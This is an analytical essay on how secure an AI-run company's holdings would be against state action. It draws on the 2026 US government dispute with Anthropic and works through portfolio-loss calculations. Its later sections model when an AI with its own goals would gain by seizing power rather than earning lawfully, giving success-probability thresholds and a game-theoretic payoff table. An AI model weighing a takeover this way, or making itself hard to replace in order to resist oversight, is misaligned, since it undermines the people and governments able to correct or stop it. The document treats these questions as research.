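The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard definition of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), where A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when it wants what A provides more, and less when it can get it elsewhere more easily. The only doctor in a town loses power over her patients when another one arrives, even though she is as good as before.

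Emerson's definition applies in both directions. An AI-run company needs its customers' money, and if it sells mostly to one government, it may need that government more than the government needs it. The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes this imbalance between countries. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Ending the trade would have hurt both countries, but Bulgaria would have had much more trouble finding other partners, so Germany could influence it without making an open threat.

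Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), distinguished sensitivity, the immediate loss from a disruption, from vulnerability, the loss that remains after the victim has adjusted. Two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil may suffer equally when the price jumps, but if only one can switch to its own wells at moderate cost, only the other is very vulnerable. An AI service whose failure causes chaos for a week may therefore give its provider little lasting power if customers can then replace it.

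Dependence can also fade after the provider has done its work. The obsolescing bargain, which Vernon set out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), can weaken a service provider as it weakens a data center's owner once the site is built. A tax office, for example, may need an AI to design a new system for processing returns, but need it much less to run the system. A provider loses bargaining power more slowly if it keeps offering something new. Stephen Kobrin (1987) studied more than 500 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in developing countries and did not find the steady loss of bargaining power that was familiar from mining. An AI that keeps improving its service may be more like those manufacturers than like a mining company.

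### Substitution time

The time that customers would need to replace a service is its substitution time. Suppose that losing the AI's scheduling would cost the hospitals $1 million on the first day, and that the daily loss would fall steadily to zero over *T* days as they built a replacement. The total harm is then

*c* = ½ × $1 million × *T*

In the earlier example, the $50 million of harm corresponds to a *T* of 100 days. After the hospitals train their own staff, the harm falls to $2 million, which corresponds to a *T* of 4 days. With the same $10 million benefit and $100,000 official cost, the government would have reason to freeze the company's account once *T* fell below about 20 days.

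The $1 million is the hospitals' sensitivity. Their vulnerability is zero under the formula's assumption that the replacement eventually matches the original. If the replacement were permanently worse by $10,000 a day, the hospitals would lose another $3.65 million every year.

A government can also shorten the substitution time by paying to train staff. Once they are trained, the freeze is worth $7.9 million to the government after subtracting the harm and the official cost, so it has reason to spend up to that much on training. The company's protection may therefore last only until the staff are trained.

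### The US government's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence of how a state treats an AI service it relies on. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put models on the government's classified networks.

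In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on February 24 but said he had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it comply.

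Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using them six months to phase them out. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by September 1.

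Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing them in public, and had not given it a chance to respond first. The law in her case also required a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description.

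The other law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend this designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. It found that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to justify the designation.

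Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, while the California injunction blocks the wider ban.

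### How quickly the government replaced Claude

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. According to the California court's order, the government's personnel office blocked access on the Friday of Trump's announcement, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff on the Monday to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it apparently cut off the service before it knew who relied on it. These agencies were probably using Claude for office work that rival models could also do. But the speed of the cutoff doesn't show how easily they could replace Claude, and the order doesn't record how much work suffered.

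The military took longer to remove Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. On September 26 ETV Bharat wrote that the appeals court's ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude, which may mean the removal was unfinished more than three weeks after the deadline. On November 20 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for tasks that Anthropic refused to allow, but he did not rule out other uses.

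The military therefore probably needed months to switch suppliers, but the 180-day deadline is weak evidence for a more exact figure. Officials set it before the work began, and it may have been longer than some offices needed and too short for others. The Pentagon also had help that other customers might lack. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

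Contractors had more trouble than the agencies. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But trade groups told the California court that some firms' products already included work done with Claude, so those firms might have to redesign what they sold to the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in November that contractors relying on Anthropic's models still faced legal risk and disruption. The government could impose these burdens because most of them fell on others.

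The government was more patient with a model it could not easily replace. In April, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a risk, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". This fits Emerson's account, in which power depends on how easily the other side can get what it needs elsewhere. The injunction, which had suspended Trump's ban by then, may also have contributed.

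A court can return a frozen deposit, but it will rarely make a customer depend on a supplier again. Anthropic's victory in California did not restore the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and her March injunction did not require it to use Claude.

Losing the Pentagon as a customer did not ruin Anthropic, which had many others. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company that sold only to the government would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon.

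This was dependence on a company rather than on an AI acting for itself, since Claude did not negotiate, own anything or decide how Anthropic spent its revenue. Anthropic also had free-speech rights, wealthy investors and a lot of outside support, including briefs from former judges, retired military officers and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. An AI-run company could claim some of the same rights, but it might find less support if officials said they were protecting the public from an AI.

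### User protests over GPT-4o

Dependence can also come from attachment. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warm manner and compared losing it to losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back. He later admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on for their work.

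OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and did not restore it despite new protests. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, since only subscribers could still choose it. But by making GPT-5 the default and waiting six months, OpenAI had reduced the number of people who would notice the loss.

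For users who wanted GPT-4o's particular personality, a better model was no substitute, so they may have needed a very long time to replace it. They still could not keep the model, because their losses were not large enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision a second time. These users might find a government even harder to persuade, because it does not need their subscriptions, although it would have to consider their votes.

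### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a single letter. The letter, which Anthropic received on June 12, was an order under export control law that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. It gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

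The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for all customers the same day because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and access returned on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The suspension shows more about how quickly the government can act than about how much customers depend on the models. The models were Anthropic's newest, so few customers could have built much on them, and the company's older models stayed available throughout. Some customers presumably lost time, but no one appears to have published a reliable estimate of the total. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, told businesses to expect new safeguards and changes in access after the models returned.

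About a week before the suspension ended, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A state can weaken the protection an AI gets from its customers' dependence by making exceptions for the customers whose losses matter most to the state. In the hospital example, the government could freeze the company's savings but let it keep paying for its computers. The hospitals would notice no change, but the AI would lose the use of the rest of its wealth.

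Anthropic made concessions afterward, promising to give federal authorities its most advanced models for testing before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove suggests that the company wanted good relations with the government before its stock market listing, which investors might have avoided if the government could switch off its models at any time. Anthropic seems to have needed the government's permission more than the government needed Fable 5.

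### Whether dependence is the most secure holding

Dependence on an AI's services seems like the safest asset the AI could have, because a state can't transfer it to the treasury and ending it may anger voters, stop factories or endanger patients. Even a cheap product can matter a great deal if it has no ready substitute, as carmakers learned when they ran short of Nexperia's chips.

Dependence on an AI's services gives the AI less protection as substitutes appear. Several companies now sell general-purpose AI models, and a customer who uses one to write reports or answer questions can often change supplier in days. A service built around one hospital system's records and practices is harder to replace, because another provider would have to learn them first. Dependence therefore probably protects an AI better when it rests on local knowledge than on general ability.

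A customer with a copy of an AI's weights may no longer need the original provider. The Pentagon and its contractors ran Claude on systems that Anthropic could not access, and the California court found that the company could not alter or shut down a model running there. The Pentagon could have kept using its copy if it had been willing to ignore its contract. The copy would slowly have become outdated, but a government needs it only until a replacement is ready.

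States can also prepare by keeping reserves. Russia supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas imports in 2021 and stopped deliveries through its main pipeline at the end of August 2022. By then Germany had been filling its storage sites and buying from other countries for months. It opened its first floating terminal for liquefied gas that December and got through the winter without rationing, although prices were very high. A government could similarly keep a second AI supplier under contract, or a tested model on its own machines. Both would cost money, but either could cut the time needed to replace an AI's services from months to days.

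Visible dependence on an AI may prompt a state to act early, while acting is still easy. In the Anthropic case, officials objected to relying on a supplier that could refuse certain tasks. The appeals court accepted this as a lawful reason for exclusion, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use the same law against other domestic suppliers. An AI that gained influence by becoming necessary would give officials the same reason to look for alternatives.

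Governments often fail to act early on their dependence on a supplier. Germany increased its reliance on Russian gas after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, despite years of warnings from its allies, because the gas was cheap and the danger seemed remote. A government might tolerate dependence on an AI for the same reasons, especially if the dependence grew in small steps across many agencies and no official was responsible for the total.

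A law-abiding AI would also have trouble using its customers' dependence as leverage against the state. Trump told Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out of its services or face civil and criminal consequences. If a court ordered an AI-run company to keep serving hospitals for six months while they switched to a rival, the company would have to help them switch. The hospitals would then lose little, and the government would avoid the harm that had deterred it. The AI could keep its leverage by refusing to help, but that would break the law. It could also make its service hard to leave, but that would give the state another reason to act.

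### Gradual disempowerment

The opposite worry is that states might become so dependent on AI that they could no longer act against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) makes this case, arguing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI took over most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Voters might keep their formal rights while officials, companies and culture responded less to them and more to whatever kept the AI systems running.

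The argument holds even if no AI rebels or wants power. A government that relied on taxes from AI-run companies would avoid harming them, much as some oil-rich governments protect their oil industry and listen less to taxpayers. Competition would push other governments the same way, since a country that insisted on human workers might fall behind. Substitution time would also grow, because fewer people would learn to do the work that AI had taken over. A government that could at first replace an AI tax office in three months might need ten years once the last trained inspectors had retired.

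Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, commented online on the paper that he thought this outcome was implausible if developers could make each AI system follow its user's intentions at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them about a loss of influence and help them prevent it. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power.

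Greenblatt's reply is strongest for people who own valuable assets or have capable AI advisers. It is less reassuring for someone whose only influence came from work that nobody needs anymore, since good advice does not restore a worker's power to strike. It also depends on developers solving an unsolved technical problem. But even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the long run, no government seems close to losing its ability to choose today. The American agencies that dropped Claude did so within days.

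The disempowerment argument is also about AI systems as a group. A government that could not do without AI might still easily replace any one system with another. This dependence would protect a particular AI only if its rivals refused to take over its work, or if the government could not tell the systems apart.

### Scoring dependence

| Measure | Service with ready substitutes | Service without ready substitutes |
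|---|---|---|
| Control points | Several can stop the service, such as the company that sells it or the firm that hosts it. | The same firms can stop it, but none of them can replace it. |
| Time | Hours to stop, days or weeks to replace | Hours to stop, months or years to replace |
| Reach of one state | Full over its own agencies and local providers, weak over foreign customers | Much the same, though other states may object if their citizens lose the service |
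| What the state gets | Nothing directly, but more freedom to act against the AI's other holdings | The same, once it has a replacement |
| Cost and harm to others | Low, apart from the cost of switching | Potentially higher than for any other holding, unless the state phases the service out or exempts important customers |

An AI gets hardly any security from a service that customers can replace within days, but one that would take years to replace might protect it better than any bank account or patent. Such a service could also protect those assets, as it did the hospital company's account. But this security depends on governments and rivals not preparing alternatives, and an AI that obeys the law can do little to prevent that preparation.

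## A worked comparison of a mixed portfolio

A company that sells an AI service to hospitals would probably also have a bank account, some servers and a few patents. A government deciding whether to act against it would consider all of these together. This table compares the scores for each kind of holding.

| Holding | Control points | Time | Reach of one state | What the state gets | Cost and harm to others |
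|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits and listed securities | Several | Hours or days to freeze | Full at home, weaker abroad | Cash or saleable assets, after forfeiture | Low for one account |
| Controlling stake | Several | A day for votes, up to years for title | Full over the company, weak over foreign subsidiaries | Possibly a business | Potentially very high |
| Small stakes in a fund | Several | Days to freeze | Full for the fund's home state | Little, unless it forfeits the stakes | Low if only the AI loses control |
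| Owned data center | Several | Hours to cut the power | Full at home, weaker abroad | Machines that quickly lose value | High if other tenants lose service |
| Rented computing | Several | Minutes | Full over local providers | Nothing | Low for one account |
| Stablecoins | Several | Minutes to freeze | Very wide for the United States | Replacement tokens, after forfeiture | Low for one wallet |
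| Bitcoin | Fewer | Minutes with the key, perhaps never without it | Weak abroad | The coins, if it has the key | Low for one wallet |
| Patents and copyright | Several | From no delay to over a year | Its own grants only | Cheaper use | Low or negative at first |
| Secrets and model weights | Several | Minutes to publish, months or years for deletion | Worldwide if it publishes, its own territory if it bans use | A copy, or nothing | Low to high |
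| Service with substitutes | Several | Days or weeks to replace | Full over its own agencies and local providers | More freedom to act | Low |
| Service without substitutes | Several can stop it, none can replace it | Months or years to replace | Much the same | The same, once it has a replacement | Potentially the highest |

Only bitcoin has few control points, so their number does little to distinguish the holdings. Reach and harm to others distinguish them better. A company's total loss would also depend on how much of each holding it has and where.

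### A portfolio of $100 million

Suppose an AI directs a company with assets of $100 million, and the company's home state tries to end the AI's use of them. The AI's loss is

loss = Σ (value × share within the state's reach × fraction lost when reached)

with one term for each holding. If the company has $15 million in deposits and 60 percent of the money is in banks the state can give orders to, the AI loses 15 × 0.6 × 1 = $9 million.

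The values, reaches and fractions in the next table are all assumptions, and the losses are calculated from them. In case A the home state acts alone, and in case B it acts with a coalition of other states.

| Holding | Value, $m (assumed) | Fraction lost (assumed) | Reach in A (assumed) | Loss in A, $m | Reach in B (assumed) | Loss in B, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 15 | 1 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
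| Shares | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Hardware | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Stablecoins | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Bitcoin | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Patents | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Secret weights | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Total | 100 | | | 50.75 | | 86.45 |

The fraction for shares is slightly below 1 because some income might still get through to the AI. The fraction for weights is 0.5 because a state that takes a copy leaves the company with its own, less valuable copy. Stablecoins have a reach of 1, assuming their issuers obey the home state, which is realistic for the United States but less so for a small country.

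One state acting alone therefore ends the AI's use of about half the portfolio. Hardware accounts for $20 million of the loss, mainly because the company owns so much of it. The AI loses the most per dollar held on stablecoins.

Banks use a similar formula for loans. Under standards published by the BIS, an organization of central banks, a bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would then lose and by the amount outstanding. The portfolio formula leaves out the probability, so the $50.75 million is what the AI would lose if the state acted against everything it could reach. If the chance of that in a year were 10 percent, the expected loss for the year would be about $5 million.

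In case B the AI loses at least 90 percent of every holding except the shares (81 percent) and the weights (45 percent), so spreading assets across countries gives it little protection if those countries cooperate. States sometimes act together on this scale. The United States, Britain and other governments have pursued more than 100 affiliates of Chen Zhi's Prince Group, according to *Byteing Back* (Cioffi, 2026). But those governments had evidence of forced labor and fraud, and they might find it much harder to agree to act against a company that had broken no law.

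### Losing several holdings from one cause

The calculation so far assumes that the state must deal with each holding separately. In practice, one action may end several holdings. In November 2021, American tax investigators searched a house in Georgia and found about 50,491 bitcoin stolen from the online drug market Silk Road. According to the IRS's *Historic $3.36 billion cryptocurrency seizure and conviction*, the coins were in a floor safe and on a small computer in a popcorn tin, so whoever took the computer could also take the coins on it.

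The AI's bitcoin keys and the only copies of its secret weights could also be on the servers that the home state seizes in case A. The AI would then lose all $5 million of its bitcoin instead of $2.5 million, and all $5 million of its weights instead of $1.25 million. The total loss would rise from $50.75 million to $57 million.

Losing legal status would do more damage. In Britain, the property that passes to the Crown when a company ceases to exist includes land, shares and patents, according to the government's guide *Claiming money or property from a dissolved company*. If the home state dissolved the AI's company, the AI would lose the deposits, shares and patents in full:

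| Holding | Loss in A, $m | Loss in A with common causes, $m |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits, shares and patents | 22 | 45 |
| Bitcoin and weights | 3.75 | 10 |
| Hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Stablecoins | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 50.75 | 80 |

One state acting alone could then do almost as much damage as the coalition in case B. The remaining $20 million is the half of the hardware held abroad. Those machines might keep running for a while, but their owner would no longer exist and nobody would be paying for the electricity.

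The state would not necessarily get everything the AI lost. The Isle of Man Government's *Property of Dissolved Companies* explains that whether its Treasury has an interest in a Manx company's foreign assets depends on the law of the place where they are. The home state might therefore not get the company's balance at a foreign bank, but the AI would still be unable to spend it.

A British court can undo a dissolution by restoring the company, which then gets its intellectual property back, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The company can transfer that property to another firm before closing again within three months. The AI's human owner could rescue the patents this way, but the owner would decide whether an AI ran the new firm.

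Engineers call the loss of several parts from one event a common-cause failure. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear power plants, helps maintain a database of such failures, because backup equipment is little use if the same event disables it too. Suppose that deposits, shares and patents each have a 10 percent chance of reversal in a year. If the three risks are independent, the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all three holdings (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 2 of those 10 percentage points come from the chance that the AI loses its legal status, which would reverse all three, the chance of losing everything is slightly over 2 percent, about 20 times as high. The average yearly loss is $4.5 million in both cases.

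### What the state gains and loses

In case A, before adding common causes, the state recovers about $35.5 million: $9 million each from deposits and shares, $5 million from stablecoins, $2.5 million from bitcoin and $10 million from hardware that it sells at half price. The AI loses another $15.25 million that the state does not recover, though competitors may benefit from the patents.

The price of the hardware is the most uncertain part. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* puts retired chips of the Nvidia H100 class at $15,000 to $20,000 each. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* gives a retail price of $25,000 to $40,000, so half price is a reasonable middle estimate. Prices could also be much higher in a shortage. Barkr's resale price index reached 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had booked all the new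 capacity due by about September. HOBI and Barkr are both vendors in this market, so their figures may be generous. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that an old chip can become nearly worthless once it earns less than it costs to power and cool. The state would recover $25.5 million if the hardware sold for nothing and $45.5 million if it sold at full value.

The bitcoin matters less because the portfolio holds so little of it. If its price halved before the state could sell, as in Chen Zhi's case, the state would lose only $1.25 million. Officials can also steal what they seize. A former British law enforcement officer went to prison for taking 50 seized bitcoin, according to *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026).

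Losing the AI's service could matter much more than any of this. Suppose the state's economy loses $10 million for each month without the service. After about three and a half months, the loss equals the $35.5 million that the state recovers. The state therefore comes out ahead if a replacement takes one month, but not if it takes six, because the loss is then $60 million. Changing the hardware price moves the break-even point to about two and a half or four and a half months, so neither result changes.

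The answer does depend on how the harm declines. If the monthly loss fell steadily to zero as customers built a replacement, as in the hospital example, the loss over six months would total only $30 million and the state would gain by acting.

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude shows how long substitution can take. In mid-March 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products on October 5, 220 days after Hegseth's order of February 27. MyJoyOnline's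 *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, who said the delay showed these tools are "not just plug and play".

Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). One customer can therefore need months to replace a product that another could replace in very little time.

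At $10 million a month, a 220-day gap would cost over $70 million. The Pentagon avoided such a gap by using Claude while it installed the alternatives. A government willing to wait could do the same here. It could take the $25.5 million in deposits, shares, stablecoins and bitcoin immediately and leave the machines running until a replacement was ready, so dependence on the service mostly protects the hardware in this example.

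### Changing one assumption at a time

In case A, the AI loses all of its stablecoins, 60 percent of its deposits, 50 percent of its hardware, 50 percent of its bitcoin, 45 percent of its shares, 40 percent of its patents and 25 percent of its weights. Changing a single assumption usually alters this ranking.

| Assumption changed | Total loss, $m | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All the hardware is in the home state (reach 1) | 70.75 | Hardware rises from joint third to joint first |
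| Most deposits are in foreign banks (reach 0.3) | 46.25 | Deposits fall from second to sixth |
| The state finds no bitcoin keys (reach 0) | 48.25 | Bitcoin falls from joint third to last |
| An issuer of half the stablecoins refuses to help (reach 0.5) | 48.25 | Stablecoins fall from first to joint second |
| The state suspends votes but leaves dividends alone (fraction 0.5) | 46.75 | Shares fall from fifth to joint last |
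| The state bans the use of the weights (fraction 1) | 52 | Weights rise from last to joint third |
| The state cuts patent income to a tenth but does not end it (fraction 0.9) | 50.35 | None |

The order of the four assets in the middle of the ranking means little, because hardware, bitcoin, shares and patents are all within 10 percentage points of each other. Bitcoin's position depends almost entirely on whether the state can find the keys, but the portfolio contains so little bitcoin that this hardly changes the total. The location of the hardware affects the total most, changing it by $4 million for every tenth of the hardware that moves into or out of the state's reach.

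Events that hit several holdings at once change the ranking more than any of these assumptions. If the state dissolves the company and finds the keys and weights on the machines it seizes, the AI loses everything except some of the hardware. Hardware then has the smallest percentage loss, although a utility can switch off any one site within hours.

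## Whether insecure wealth weakens an AI's reasons to stay within the law

In the example portfolio, one state acting alone could end the AI's use of about half its wealth. Some people worry that this gives an AI a reason to break the law. Their argument has five steps:

1. An AI with goals of its own compares what it can get by earning lawfully with what it can get by seizing power or resources unlawfully.
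2. Earnings that a state may take are worth less than secure ones.
3. States can take or disable most of the forms in which an AI could hold its earnings.
4. States cannot make a believable promise not to do so.
5. Lawful earning is therefore worth less to the AI than its income suggests, and the AI has less reason to prefer it.

The comparison of holdings supports the claim that states can reverse most of them. The other steps need arguments of their own.

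### Comparing the lawful and unlawful paths

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued in online debates that AI systems could have good reason to pursue their goals lawfully. He expects systems with their own goals to appear well before any of them could overpower humanity. Suppose one is about as capable as a person and its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Theft or fraud would be a poor strategy, because the authorities might switch it off and it could then make no paperclips. If the law let it own property and trade, it could earn money and buy paperclips. Barnett accepts that AI systems might lawfully come to own almost all wealth, which he thinks would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself.

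One critic replied that an AI that wants paperclips would get more of them if it earned money and also got away with a profitable crime. Caring what others think keeps most people from seriously considering theft or murder. An AI might lack this motive and keep looking for crimes with a low chance of detection. Barnett answered that antisocial methods usually fail, and that societies change their rules when cheating starts to work.

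The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the AI's best "rogue" option, meaning one that seeks power in harmful and unintended ways, with its best non-rogue option. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and live abroad under another name. If she failed, she might go to prison.

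In symbols, an AI does better by staying within the law when

*L* > *p*(*W* − *k*) − (1 − *p*)*F*

Here *L* is the value of the lawful path to the AI, *p* is the chance that a grab for power succeeds, and *W* is the value of that power. *k* is the AI's dislike of what it would have to do to seize power, and *F* is its dislike of failing. Insecure wealth lowers *L*, so it changes the decision only if the AI already valued the lawful path and the grab for power fairly closely.

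The security of an AI's wealth matters most to its choice between obeying the law and attempting a takeover when it has some chance of succeeding but is far from certain to. As Carlsmith points out, the classic arguments about AI risk concern an AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would be almost certain to succeed and could choose a method it didn't mind using. Even a slight benefit would give it enough reason to take over, so a secure bank account would hardly restrain it. An AI with no chance of success would have little reason to try, however badly states treated its savings.

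The lawful path might also be worth little to begin with. A commenter on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that AI systems would value their harmless alternatives at "very close to zero". The commenter expected almost no overlap between AI and human values, and doubted that people could bind themselves to share with AI systems.

### What a yearly risk of loss does to future income

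Suppose an AI-run company earns *y* a year and the AI discounts future income at a rate *r*, so that a dollar next year is worth slightly less to it than a dollar today. Each year there is also a risk *h* that a state ends the income for good. A dollar due in *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) today if it is certain to arrive, and the chance that the income still exists by then is e^(−*ht*). Adding up all future income gives

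*L* = *y* / (*r* + *h*)

The risk of loss therefore acts like a higher discount rate. The table shows what an income of $1 million a year is worth to two AI systems, one more patient than the other.

| Yearly risk of total loss (*h*) | Value at *r* = 5%, $m | Value at *r* = 1%, $m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 1% | 16.7 | 50 |
| 5% | 10 | 16.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.8 |

Patience should make an AI easier to trust, because a patient AI places more value on the future income it would lose by breaking the law. Insecure wealth removes most of that advantage. A 1 percent yearly risk of losing the wealth reduces the value of that income by half for the patient AI and by a sixth for the less patient one.

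A state may also take only part of the wealth. If each reversal ends a fraction *f* of the remaining income, *hf* replaces *h* in the formula. In the example portfolio, the home state could end the use of 51 percent of the assets, with an assumed 10 percent chance of acting each year. If income falls in proportion and the state can act repeatedly, this is about as bad as a 5 percent yearly risk of losing everything.

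Suppose the employee in Carlsmith's example earns $300,000 a year and discounts future income at 5 percent. A permanently secure job is worth $6 million to her, which is more than the $5 million she can expect from the theft. If she has a 5 percent chance each year of losing the job and never finding another, the job is worth only $3 million, and she would do better financially by stealing. She may still stay honest because she hates lying or fears prison.

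### Savers, spenders and AI systems that want little

How much an AI loses in a seizure depends partly on whether it spends or saves its money. Suppose two AIs each earn $1 million a year, and one spends it on computing time as it comes in while the other saves for a $20 million data center. If a state empties their companies' accounts after ten years but lets them keep trading, the spender loses perhaps a month's income, about $83,000, while the saver loses $10 million. If the risk of such a seizure is 5 percent a year, the saver has only a 36 percent chance of getting through the 20 years it needs without one (0.95^20).

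An AI that spends quickly is much less exposed to a frozen account than one that saves, but its future income is just as exposed to a change in its legal status. If the state dissolves both companies or bans AI systems from running them, the spender loses the next year's computing time just as the saver does.

An AI that wants little might seem safer because it has less use for power. Suppose it has no use for more than $100,000 a year. If that income is secure, it is worth $2 million at a discount rate of 5 percent, and the AI has no reason to seize power because doing so could not give it anything more that it wants.

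With a 5 percent yearly risk of loss, the lawful income is worth only $1 million. Taking power would now give the AI security it lacks. If it would lose only its income by failing and doesn't mind the methods, it would gain by trying whenever its chance of success was above 50 percent. That is a high threshold, but a secure income would have removed the motive altogether.

An ambitious AI needs only a small chance of success to gain from breaking the law, and insecure wealth makes the required chance even smaller. If success would be worth $1 billion to it and its secure lawful income is worth $20 million, it gains by trying once its chance of success passes 2 percent. With the same 5 percent yearly risk of losing that income, the required chance falls to 1 percent.

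### Why a promise not to take the wealth is hard to believe

A state could try to remove the risk by promising to leave lawful AI-held wealth alone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to explain why an AI might not believe such a promise. They consider AI systems that have some chance of overpowering people but can't be sure of succeeding.

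In their starting model, AI systems have no rights. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, an attack includes shutting the AI systems down or retraining them, while for the AI systems it means permanently disempowering people. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

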